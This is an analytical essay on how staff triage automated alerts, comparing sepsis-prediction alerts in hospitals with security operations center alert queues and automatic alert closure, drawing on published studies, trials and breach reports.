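The weak point is the nurse's phone call to the physician. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the physicians trusted it less and complained that calls interrupted them without adding anything new. One physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a busy doctor, and one felt unable to push for antibiotics with physicians who didn't know her team. A nurse with time to review every case may still have little effect if the physician has already thought of sepsis or won't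 listen.

Duke has shown that the model is accurate, but there is little evidence on whether the calls help patients. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 encounters at another health system and found that it predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. They did not measure what happened to patients after a nurse phoned.

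### Alerts for the staff treating the patient

Johns Hopkins's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts the physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) who is treating the patient. That clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page that lists the measurements behind each alert, stars the most important ones, and lets the clinician order treatment. At the hospital studied, the software waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. This reduced the warning time but let clinicians check the alert against something they could see.

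At the University of California, San Diego, the alert goes to emergency nurses. A model called COMPOSER predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. If the score is above the threshold, a message appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024) chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or testing is already under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately.

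If the nurse answers that they suspect no infection, the software sends no further alerts about that patient for eight hours, and the physician may never learn that there was an alert. After either of the other answers, the pause lasts 12 hours. If the nurse closes the chart without answering, the patient continues to get ordinary care.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluates a system that also alerts the nurse. An alert led clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting of the whole team about the child. A huddle brings more judgment to each case than a single nurse can, but every false alert takes up several people's time.

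### Whether clinicians can tell which alerts are true

TREWS is an unusually good source of evidence on what reviewers do, because clinicians record a judgment on each alert. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covered 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years. The software flagged 31,591 of them, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, but only 73% within three hours. The table is based on the study's figures and uses its later review of the records to determine who had sepsis.

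| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts evaluated | 7,621 | about 20,600 |
| Alerts confirmed | 5,388 | about 5,260 |
| Share confirmed | 71% | about 25% |

Clinicians were almost three times as likely to confirm a true alert as a false one, so they were really reviewing the alerts. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated if confirming an alert led to treatment that made the patient more likely to count as having sepsis. Clinicians also dismissed more than a quarter of the true alerts, which suggests that their judgment has limits too.

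Staff were still less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night. But staff who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were more likely to evaluate the next one, the opposite of what we would expect if alerts simply desensitized them.

### Why patients with prompt answers do better

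When a clinician confirmed a true TREWS alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or didn't evaluate it in time. Boussina and colleagues report that Adams and colleagues (2022), studying the same system, found fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

These comparisons can be misleading because clinicians don't confirm alerts at random. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert quickly and would probably have ordered antibiotics quickly anyway. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts for patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Patients with several serious problems are more likely to die, however clinicians respond to the alert.

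Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis and the alert has no effect on any of them. Seven hundred are straightforward cases with a 10% risk of death, and 300 are complicated cases with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for straightforward cases and 40% of the alerts for complicated ones.

| | Straightforward | Complicated | Total | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 560 | 120 | 680 | 11.8% |
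| Not promptly confirmed | 140 | 180 | 320 | 15.6% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut the death rate by almost four percentage points even though it has no effect. The Hopkins researchers adjusted for differences like these, but such adjustments can only cover differences that appear in the health record, which may not show that a doctor was worried by how a patient looked.

Boussina and colleagues adjusted their COMPOSER data for age, sex, other illnesses, organ damage and how busy the department was. Patients whose nurse answered "no infection suspected" still got antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than patients whose nurse gave no answer, a difference just short of statistical significance. A nurse who suspects no infection is very unlikely to have sped up the antibiotics, so either the two groups of patients differed in some way that the adjustment missed, or the estimate was very imprecise.

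### Before and after the alert

One way to avoid this problem is to compare all patients with sepsis before and after a hospital turns on its alerts, whether or not staff answered them. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients from the two years before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after it. The share who received all the recommended sepsis care rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The in-hospital death rate after the launch was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, or about 22 fewer deaths.

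The death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The "expected" figure of 11.4% is a statistical model's prediction of the rate without COMPOSER, taking account of seasons, trends and the mix of patients. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a predicted rise that didn't happen. The prediction could be right, since sepsis is deadlier in winter, but the result depends heavily on it.

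The number of alerts gives another reason for doubt. The two emergency departments had about 235 a month, or roughly 1,120 over the whole period. COMPOSER's PPV was about 20% in earlier tests, which would make about 225 of these alerts true. Preventing 22 deaths among 225 patients would mean lowering their risk of death by about ten percentage points, but the expected death rate for all patients with sepsis was only 11.4%. The PPV may have been higher in practice, or the flagged patients may have been much sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. If so, some of the benefit came from this awareness rather than from the alerts, and might fade.

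The pediatric evaluation found smaller changes. Average time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a borderline significant change, and children got fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The 30-day death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What randomized trials found

MetroHealth tested version 1 of the Epic model, the version that performed badly at Michigan. The hospital first ran it silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it would have produced fewer than 12 alerts a day in the emergency department (Tarabichi 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). Among flagged patients with a suspected infection, 27% died or spent at least three days in intensive care.

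In the trial, the last digit of a patient's internal ID determined whether staff saw the alert. For half the patients, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist got a notification. For the others, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone, so they got standard care. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 598 patients, and Tarabichi's presentation adds detail.

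| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 313 | 285 |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 1.4 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of the hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% |

All of these differences except the one in deaths were statistically significant. The share of patients who got antibiotics was about the same in both groups, so the alert seems to have sped up treatment without causing much unnecessary treatment.

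The pharmacist probably deserves some of the credit. A better prediction can help a doctor order antibiotics sooner, but it doesn't speed up their delivery from the pharmacy to the patient. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so a hospital that installs only the flag shouldn't expect the same result.

SCREEN, a much larger trial, took place on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert fired when a patient reached two points on qSOFA, a simple rule that gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. The alerts were hidden on every ward at first, then became visible on another five randomly chosen wards every two months. This stepped-wedge design lets every ward get the alerts eventually and still allows a comparison of results with and without them.

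*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff had to respond to sepsis alerts. The bedside nurse had to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The physician had to record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis, but could choose "remind me later", which brought the message back the next time they opened the file. The ward's charge nurse also got a notification on a mobile device, and managers could see how many alerts staff had answered and how quickly.

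Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that in-hospital deaths within 90 days were almost the same with visible alerts (3.2%) as with hidden ones (3.1%). After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because the wards got visible alerts later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19. The results are hard to interpret because the adjusted figure depends on how well the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

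The adjusted figure implies about one death avoided for every 206 admissions, or roughly 140 in all. Changes in care were fairly modest by comparison. About 330 more flagged patients received fluids within 12 hours than would have at the rates seen with hidden alerts, and about 170 more had a lactate test. It would be remarkable if these changes prevented 140 deaths, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

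Other trials also suggest that alerts speed up treatment more reliably than they improve survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Arabi and colleagues cite two trials in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, that found no benefit from sepsis alerts. Intensive care staff already watch patients closely, so an alert has less to add. The emergency physicians at Duke made a similar point about themselves and suggested that Sepsis Watch would be more useful to less experienced doctors or in hospitals with fewer resources.

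### How an alert with a low PPV can help

The MetroHealth trial is good evidence that an alert with a low PPV can still be useful. Most flagged patients neither died nor needed a long stay in intensive care, yet the alert led to faster treatment. This was probably possible because there were few alerts and a pharmacist was expecting them.

Nurses using COMPOSER received even fewer alerts, at 1.65 each per month. With a PPV of 20%, a nurse would see a true alert only about once every three months, yet nurses answered about 94% of all alerts. Checking a patient who probably doesn't have sepsis is easy once or twice a month, but it would be much harder with the 21 to 35 alerts per case that version 2 of the Epic model produced.

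Whether an alert is worth answering also depends on what the response involves. By the earlier rule for when to answer an alarm, if a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary look at the patient, looking is worthwhile at any PPV above about 5%. If the response is a set of tests and treatments that, when unnecessary, is five times as bad as an unnecessary look, the PPV has to be above 20%. An alert with a PPV between these thresholds is accurate enough to justify a nurse's visit but not automatic treatment.

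None of these trials tested an alert that interrupted staff dozens of times for each true case, so they don't show that such an alert would help. They also provide little evidence that alerts are safe for patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues didn't measure how COMPOSER's false alerts affected antibiotic use. In SCREEN, patients were more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment when alerts were visible, and more likely to have infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

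### When policy requires a response

A hospital can also require staff to act on an alert, in which case the score can determine a patient's care even if nobody is tired or overloaded. Suppose a policy requires a nurse to draw blood for a lactate test from every flagged patient. The nurse examines a patient and concludes that pain explains the fast heartbeat, but follows the policy and draws the blood. If the score had been slightly lower, the patient wouldn't have had the test. This is de facto delegation, even though the nurse reviewed the case carefully and disagreed with the alert.

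The usual remedies for alert fatigue wouldn't help, because the nurse would still have to draw the blood even with half as many alerts or twice as many colleagues. It would help if the nurse were allowed to decline the test and record a reason, without fear of punishment if the patient later turns out to have sepsis.

There is a reasonable case for such policies, because clinicians' judgment isn't always reliable. In the TREWS study, Henry and colleagues looked at 2,463 true alerts that clinicians evaluated promptly, nearly all for patients who went on to receive at least four days of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 (29%) of these alerts. A mandatory blood test might have led them to reconsider some of these cases, with little harm to the patients who didn't have sepsis. The case for mandatory treatment is much weaker, since a large dose of fluid can harm someone with heart or kidney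 failure.

SCREEN's designers made a sensible compromise by requiring staff to assess the patient and record the result, while leaving tests and treatment to the medical team. Nurses and physicians each acknowledged more than 70% of flagged patients' alerts, but only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours. Not testing may have been the right decision in most cases, but a high acknowledgment rate on a manager's dashboard is weak evidence that the alerts affected care.

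Staff can also feel obliged to follow an alert when no rule requires it. When Duke's nurses first phoned emergency physicians, some worried that they could face a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Clinicians who used TREWS told Henry and colleagues that they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it, but several worried that regulators might use such systems to standardize care against a clinician's judgment, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. The record of an alert can put pressure on a doctor because others may read it later, knowing what happened to the patient.

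### Letting a language model settle uncertain alerts

COMPOSER already holds back some alerts. If a patient's data differ too much from its training cases, it labels the prediction "indeterminate" instead of alerting the nurse. Earlier work found that this cut false alarms by 75%. But patients with unusual data then get ordinary care by default, and their sepsis may be the hardest for staff to recognize.

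COMPOSER-LLM, a later version, gives uncertain cases to a language model, which checks the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or evidence against it. Notes often contain information that vital signs and lab results lack, such as another explanation for a fever, so this could remove many false alerts. But notes also record what doctors and nurses already think. A language model that relies on them may dismiss an alert because nobody has mentioned an infection, even though the alert is meant to find infections that nobody has noticed.

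The nurse still examines the patients whose alerts get through and decides whether to call a physician. Fewer false alerts should give the nurse more time for each one. But the nurse never sees the alerts that the language model filters out, so the model makes the decision for those patients unless someone regularly checks their charts.

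## The alert queue in a security operations center

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for break-ins. Many organizations run their own, while others hire a company that watches several customers at once. A center's alert queue can be thousands of times longer than the ones in the last section. The two emergency departments that used COMPOSER had about 235 sepsis alerts a month combined, and a security center can get that many in three minutes.

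The teams are small. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys these centers every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common team size is two to ten people and that 79% of centers operate around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so ten people working 40 hours each would average 2.4 people on duty at a time, and leave and other work would reduce the number available to read alerts.

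### How an alert reaches an analyst

Alerts come from programs on laptops and servers, devices that inspect network traffic, and other systems' logs. Many of these tools compare activity with rules that describe known attacks. A central system collects the results, converts them to a common format and combines related ones, so several weak signs about the same machine can become one stronger alert.

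For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centers, most of them in the UK. Interviewees described much the same routine everywhere. An analyst opens an alert and tries to work out whether the activity is ongoing, what was running on the machine, and whether a recent network change explains it. Most centers have a playbook that lists the steps. First-tier analysts, usually the most junior, either close the alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues, who can investigate in depth and disconnect the machine if necessary.

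At an outside provider, even a correct escalation may not stop an attack unless the customer acts on it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down.

The same thing happens when nobody opens the alert. It moves down the list as newer alerts arrive and eventually ages out, while whatever caused it continues. This default is worse than in a hospital, where a patient without an alert still gets ordinary care from nurses and doctors. A server that an attacker controls may get no attention until somebody notices the damage.

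Some tools block suspicious activity as soon as they detect it, so the block stays in place if nobody reads the alert. If the tool is wrong, the block disrupts someone's legitimate use of the network. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centers don't trust the tools enough to let them make automatic decisions that could disrupt the business.

### Severity labels and the cut line

Most alerts carry a severity label, such as low, medium, high or critical. Whoever writes a detection rule usually chooses the label, and the central system may raise it if the machine is important or several tools have flagged it. The label is a triage score with only a few values. When analysts work from the top of the list and run out of time, the label determines which alerts go unreviewed.

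In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 47% of practitioners said they used the severity label, and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal network activity.

Whoever labels a detection rule can also decide, before it produces any alerts, that none of them will require a response on its own. At the commercial center that Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), about 9,000 of 290,000 detection rules were labeled "informational". Analysts used alerts from these rules as supporting evidence or to look for threats, but such an alert wasn't meant to start an investigation by itself.

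The security company Intezer reports in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labeled low-severity or informational. For incidents on laptops, servers and similar devices, the share was nearly 2%. Intezer estimates that a typical organization with 450,000 alerts a year misses about 50 real threats among such alerts.

If 50 threats are about 1% of the total, the typical organization in Intezer's figures has around 5,000 real threats a year, or 14 a day. The center that Teuwen and colleagues studied reported only 42 incidents in 13 months for two customers combined, so Intezer must be counting much smaller events, or many that the center would have called failed attempts.

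If the 1% figure is accurate, 99% of incidents began with a higher severity label, so a center that can't open every alert should do far better by following the labels than by choosing at random. The harder problem is correcting the low labels that were wrong. As The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) points out, threats in alerts that nobody investigates never come to light, so the center can't learn which labels to correct.

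### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

Companies rarely publish their alert records. The best public evidence comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which had a nine-member security team. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, the center let Yang, Chen and colleagues analyze 115,617,526 network alerts from 2018 to 2022. They also obtained its reports on successful attacks.

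| | April 2018 to August 2020 | December 2020 to July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 134,738 | 24,965 |
| Alerts a day left after automatic blocking | 134,738 (no blocking yet) | 13,764 |
| Time per alert if all nine staff did eight hours of triage a day | 1.9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time per alert left after blocking | 1.9 seconds | 19 seconds |

At ten minutes per alert, the nine analysts could properly review 432 a day, or about 3% of those left after blocking. They also had to investigate successful attacks, which took an average of 53 days from start to finish, and most attacks needed at least two analysts. The alert counts are a minimum because they cover only one monitoring tool.

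The number of alerts fell for several reasons. Unusually heavy scanning, in which outsiders probe many machines to see which ones respond, had raised the count in early 2018. The center later improved its rules. In 2020 it also began to block some sources of alerts automatically, which handled 44.9% of the alerts in the second period without an analyst.

Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from that period by cause.

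| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums because the researchers counted only clear cases. Some of the unknown alerts could have come from attacks the center never discovered.

Only about one alert in 13,000 was linked to a successful attack. Distinct attacks were rarer still, since three of them produced all 1,114 of these alerts. One attack produced 1,101 alerts, while another produced only one. An analyst reading alerts at random would have seen the first attack repeatedly and almost certainly missed the other.

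The large incident began at 3:42 am on November 10, 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later the attacker began using the server to scan other machines, and alerts started to arrive. An analyst recognized the problem and cut off the server at 7:11 am, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour period. Ranking machines by number of alerts would have put it near the top of the queue, whatever labels the individual alerts carried.

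But ranking by volume would not have helped to find an attack in the same period in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. That attack was discovered from a single alert, one of 24,921 that day. Yang and colleagues found that all three attacks stood out for their rare types or combinations of alerts. Ranking a queue by rarity is therefore promising, but three attacks are too few to test it.

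Better ranking would also not help detect attacks that raise no relevant alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alerts, so the nine staff would have missed them even if they had read every network alert perfectly. Users noticed two of these attacks, and the center learned of the other two from other people or tools. One of the four was an earlier case of cryptocurrency mining, after which the center wrote the rule that caught the later case.

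Staff working hours also affected when attacks were discovered. Over the full 20 years of attack reports, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 am and were most common on Mondays, although attacks began fairly evenly through the week. The center was open around the clock but had fewer staff at night, so an alert that arrived then could wait for the day shift.

### Why analysts blame benign triggers

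One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his center's alerts were false positives and that his team still had to look at them. Yet earlier interviews by other researchers had found that security staff didn't regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues explain the contradiction by separating two kinds of useless alert: detector errors, where the software reports something that didn't happen, and benign triggers, where the rule matches what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate cause.

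Alerts about outdated versions of Java are a typical example of benign triggers. A rule correctly reports that a machine runs a vulnerable version, but the company already knows and keeps it because an old system needs it. Analysts didn't blame the detector for these alerts. One said that most alerts in a center were benign triggers.

The line between the two isn't always clear. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule that looked for the words "drop table", a command that deletes data from a database. The rule matched the intended text, but the analyst who described it called it a poor rule. Whether these alerts count as benign triggers depends on whether the rule was meant to detect those words or an attack.

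The Illinois data support the analysts on how common benign triggers are, but they don't show that detector errors are rare, because nobody could explain the remaining 24% of alerts. The data also show that recognizing a benign trigger takes a lot of local knowledge. About 2.7 million alerts came from outside companies that the center had hired to test its defenses, and more than 2.5 million reported failures in its own logging. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a test program that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

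In Layman and Roden's experiment with intrusion alerts, participants had everything they needed on the screen, but a working analyst often has to find the person who knows the answer. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual traffic that puzzled even the networking team at the next desk, until someone discovered that a new security tool had gone live unannounced. Such inquiries can take far longer than ten minutes. A shared calendar of planned tests and changes might prevent them, but a more accurate detector wouldn't.

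Outside providers have another reason to pass on doubtful alerts. An engineer at one provider said analysts were afraid not to report things to the customer, so they reported a lot to be safe. This protects the provider but leaves the customer to review the alerts, possibly with fewer people.

### How detection rules create workload

Alerts come from rules that people write, and small choices in a rule can add thousands of alerts. Teuwen and colleagues followed two customers of a commercial center for 390 days. In that time the rules raised about 30 million alerts and the center reported 42 incidents, or roughly one for every 700,000 alerts. The analysts didn't see all of these alerts, because the count includes alerts from rules the center had already switched off for being too noisy.

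A small minority of rules created most of the work. Of the rules meant to start an investigation, only 791 ever raised an alert, and about 80% of those did so less than once a day.

One noisy rule raised an alert whenever someone outside the organization requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of these requests went to servers that didn't run ColdFusion, so they couldn't succeed. Teuwen and colleagues suggest waiting for the server's reply and raising an alert only if the page opened. Another rule matched a name that some malicious software uses to identify itself to websites. Many harmless programs use the same name, and each can set off an alert with every request.

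From 54 noisy rules like these, Teuwen and colleagues concluded that a better rule looks for the malicious act itself instead of something that often accompanies it, alerts only if the act succeeded, makes exceptions for known harmless software, and uses silencing to avoid repeat alerts. They then compared similar rules that did and didn't follow this advice. In one group, rules that looked for the act itself raised 78% fewer alerts. Among nine rules for a single well-known vulnerability, checking for success was associated with 36% fewer alerts and silencing with 99% fewer. Exceptions had no clear effect, possibly because very few rules used them.

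The most convincing evidence comes from a 27-day test in which the center ran some of its noisiest rules side by side with versions rewritten by one of its experienced analysts. The new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a drop of 98%, which works out to a fall from about 6,300 alerts a day to somewhat more than 100. Adding staff or a new detection system could not easily have achieved as much.

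On a standard set of recorded attacks, the new rules detected every kind of successful attack that the old ones had and, as intended, produced no alerts for failed attempts. But recorded attacks are a limited test, and 27 days is a short time for a center that reports an incident about every nine days.

Reporting only successful attacks can also hide early warnings. In the month before the 2021 break-in at Illinois, the attacker had scanned the network on five days, and each scan raised an alert. A rule that reports only successes would have hidden all five. But the center had about 6,800 alerts a day from failed attempts, so it's hard to see how anyone would have picked those five out. Keeping alerts from failed attempts in a log that analysts can search later seems a reasonable compromise.

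A broad rule that matches many variants of an attack should catch more of them, but in three of the six groups that Teuwen and colleagues compared, such rules also raised significantly more alerts. Switching off old rules is risky because ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

### Surveys of uninvestigated alerts

The main SANS surveys don't report how much of the queue centers leave unopened. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists having too many alerts to look into among the barriers that security leaders could choose, but doesn't estimate the share that go uninvestigated. The most commonly reported measure, for the tenth year in a row, was the number of incidents handled. A center that tracks only this number won't know how many alerts it leaves uninvestigated.

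A different SANS publication, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), states that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. The SANS Institute's summary of the paper attributes this figure to the 2025 survey, but the published survey report does not contain it. TandemTrace sponsored the paper.

The remaining estimates come mostly from companies that sell security products. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study sponsored by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for these centers. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* covers a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 professionals, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers a Prophet Security survey of 250. BridgerWise Research's *AI in the SOC* (2026) is a European survey that TandemTrace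 sponsored.

| Where reported | Company behind the figure | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpective | Crogl | 63% |
| Techzine | Vectra AI | 63% |
| The Hacker News | Intezer | about 60% |
| Fuchs | TandemTrace | nearly half |
| Expert Insights | Prophet Security | 28% |
| BridgerWise Research | TandemTrace | 24% |

All of these companies benefit if the problem looks serious, but that can't explain why the estimates differ so much. TandemTrace sponsored two reports in the same month, and one report's figure is about twice the other's.

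More likely, people count different things. Suppose a center's tools produce 4,000 alerts in a day. Software closes 3,000 of them under a written rule and groups the other 1,000 into 100 cases of ten alerts each. Analysts investigate 72 cases and never open the other 28. The center could truthfully report that it left 28% of its cases uninvestigated, that no person looked at 82% of its alerts, or that 7% of its alerts were neither closed by the rule nor investigated.

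Grouping alerts can change the volume just as much. The monitoring tool at Illinois often combined many scans from one source into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues expanded these summaries to one alert per machine scanned, the count rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million for the same network activity.

The Crogl study reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day per organization, while *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 from the Prophet Security survey. These figures are hard to compare because a few very large organizations can greatly raise an average while barely changing a median.

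"Investigated" is just as vague. In the Crogl study, seven people handled the alerts and investigated 37% of them, or about 1,600 a day. If all seven worked an eight-hour day on nothing else, they had about two minutes per alert. That may be enough to recognize a familiar benign trigger, but hardly enough to investigate. According to the SANS Institute's summary, 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts at ten minutes per alert.

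The harm from unopened alerts depends on what was in them, which these shares don't measure. Expert Insights reports that 60% of those surveyed said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. This shows that it happens to many organizations but not how often, and each could have had only one such alert in several years.

### Target and Capita

Official reports on individual incidents describe what happened to particular alerts and show where a response can fail. They are a biased sample, because ignored alerts that turn out to be harmless don't get reports.

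In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside experts, describes several warnings. Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behavior on a server around November 28. On November 30, the attackers installed software there to move the stolen data out, and a newer detection system raised an urgent alert. They began moving the data out on December 2, and the system raised more alerts when they updated the software that day and the next. Target's managers learned of the theft on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted them.

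The alerts were labeled urgent, so the severity label wasn't the problem. Some alerts were also seen and passed on, rather than left unopened below a cut line. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's center in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the new system. That is plausible, but the Senate report doesn't say how many other alerts the team was getting, so the case isn't good evidence of alert fatigue.

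Target's detection system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the security team had chosen to keep that feature off. When a doctor clicks past a drug warning, the doctor's own decision stands, whereas nobody at Target had decided to let this software run. It ran by default, and the team's earlier choice was the closest thing to a human decision about it.

An attacker got into the systems of Capita, a British outsourcing company, on March 22, 2023. On March 31, Capita discovered that it was the victim of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. The attacker took data on 6,656,037 people, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million, and they admitted the failings.

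The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the breach. Capita's target was to respond within an hour, but it took 58 hours. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*, the regulator believed that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later theft and ransomware.

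The center often had one analyst per shift. It aimed to answer 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm. But the ICO found that it had been missing its targets since at least September 2022. Managers had more than six months of evidence that the analysts could not keep up with the alerts. Trowers & Hamlins reports that Capita doubled the number of analysts after the attack.

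Understaffing may not explain the whole delay. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* reports that the alert also wasn't properly classified or escalated, which can happen in a well-staffed center. But with one person on duty, nobody else could notice the mistake, and the alert's correct label and clear deadline didn't make up for the missing staff.

### A noisy alert at the State Department

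In June 2023, the US State Department's security center responded differently to an alert with a poor record. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, described the case in its 2024 review of the intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Attackers linked to China had been reading the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including senior American officials.

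The department's staff had written their own detection rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual access to mailboxes. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity it now flagged could have been normal. The staff rated the activity a moderate event but investigated it, concluded that it was malicious and contacted Microsoft on June 16, which led to the discovery of the wider intrusion.

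One reason may be that they had written the rule themselves. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they respected alerts from rules designed for their own network, and distrusted commercial tools that didn't explain why they had raised an alert. Someone who knows what a rule looks for can also check its alerts faster, so each false alarm takes less time and a low PPV is easier to tolerate.

The department also had a detailed log of mailbox access, which its rule used and many other victims lacked. Microsoft then included that log only in more expensive subscriptions. Analysts at an organization without it could have opened every alert in their queue and still missed the intrusion. Even at the State Department, the attackers had been active for about a month before the alert and had taken roughly 60,000 emails.

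## Software that closes security alerts before analysts see them

The nine analysts at the Illinois center had time to review about 3% of the alerts left after automatic blocking. A center can have software judge the rest and close the ones that look benign. If the software wrongly closes an alert, the suspicious activity continues, as it would if nobody had opened the alert. But the alert no longer shows up in the backlog, so it looks finished.

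### From ranking to automatic closure

Software can take over the work on an alert in steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Estimates how serious an alert is and ranks the queue | Alerts above the cut line |
| Enrich | Adds context, such as earlier alerts from the same machine | The same alerts, with more information |
| Recommend | Suggests a verdict | The alert and the suggested verdict |
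| Close or escalate | Closes alerts it judges benign and passes on the rest | Only the alerts it passes on |

Automatic closure removes a case from human view altogether. A triage score can do the same earlier if it falls below the cutoff.

A bad score can hide many attacks from analysts. *CT0* (2026) tested a trained model on 1.6 million alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups, with enough review time for about a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking kept only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. Choosing at random would have kept about 25%, so this center would have been better off without the model. The model had little information, since its only inputs were the type of alert and a rough count.

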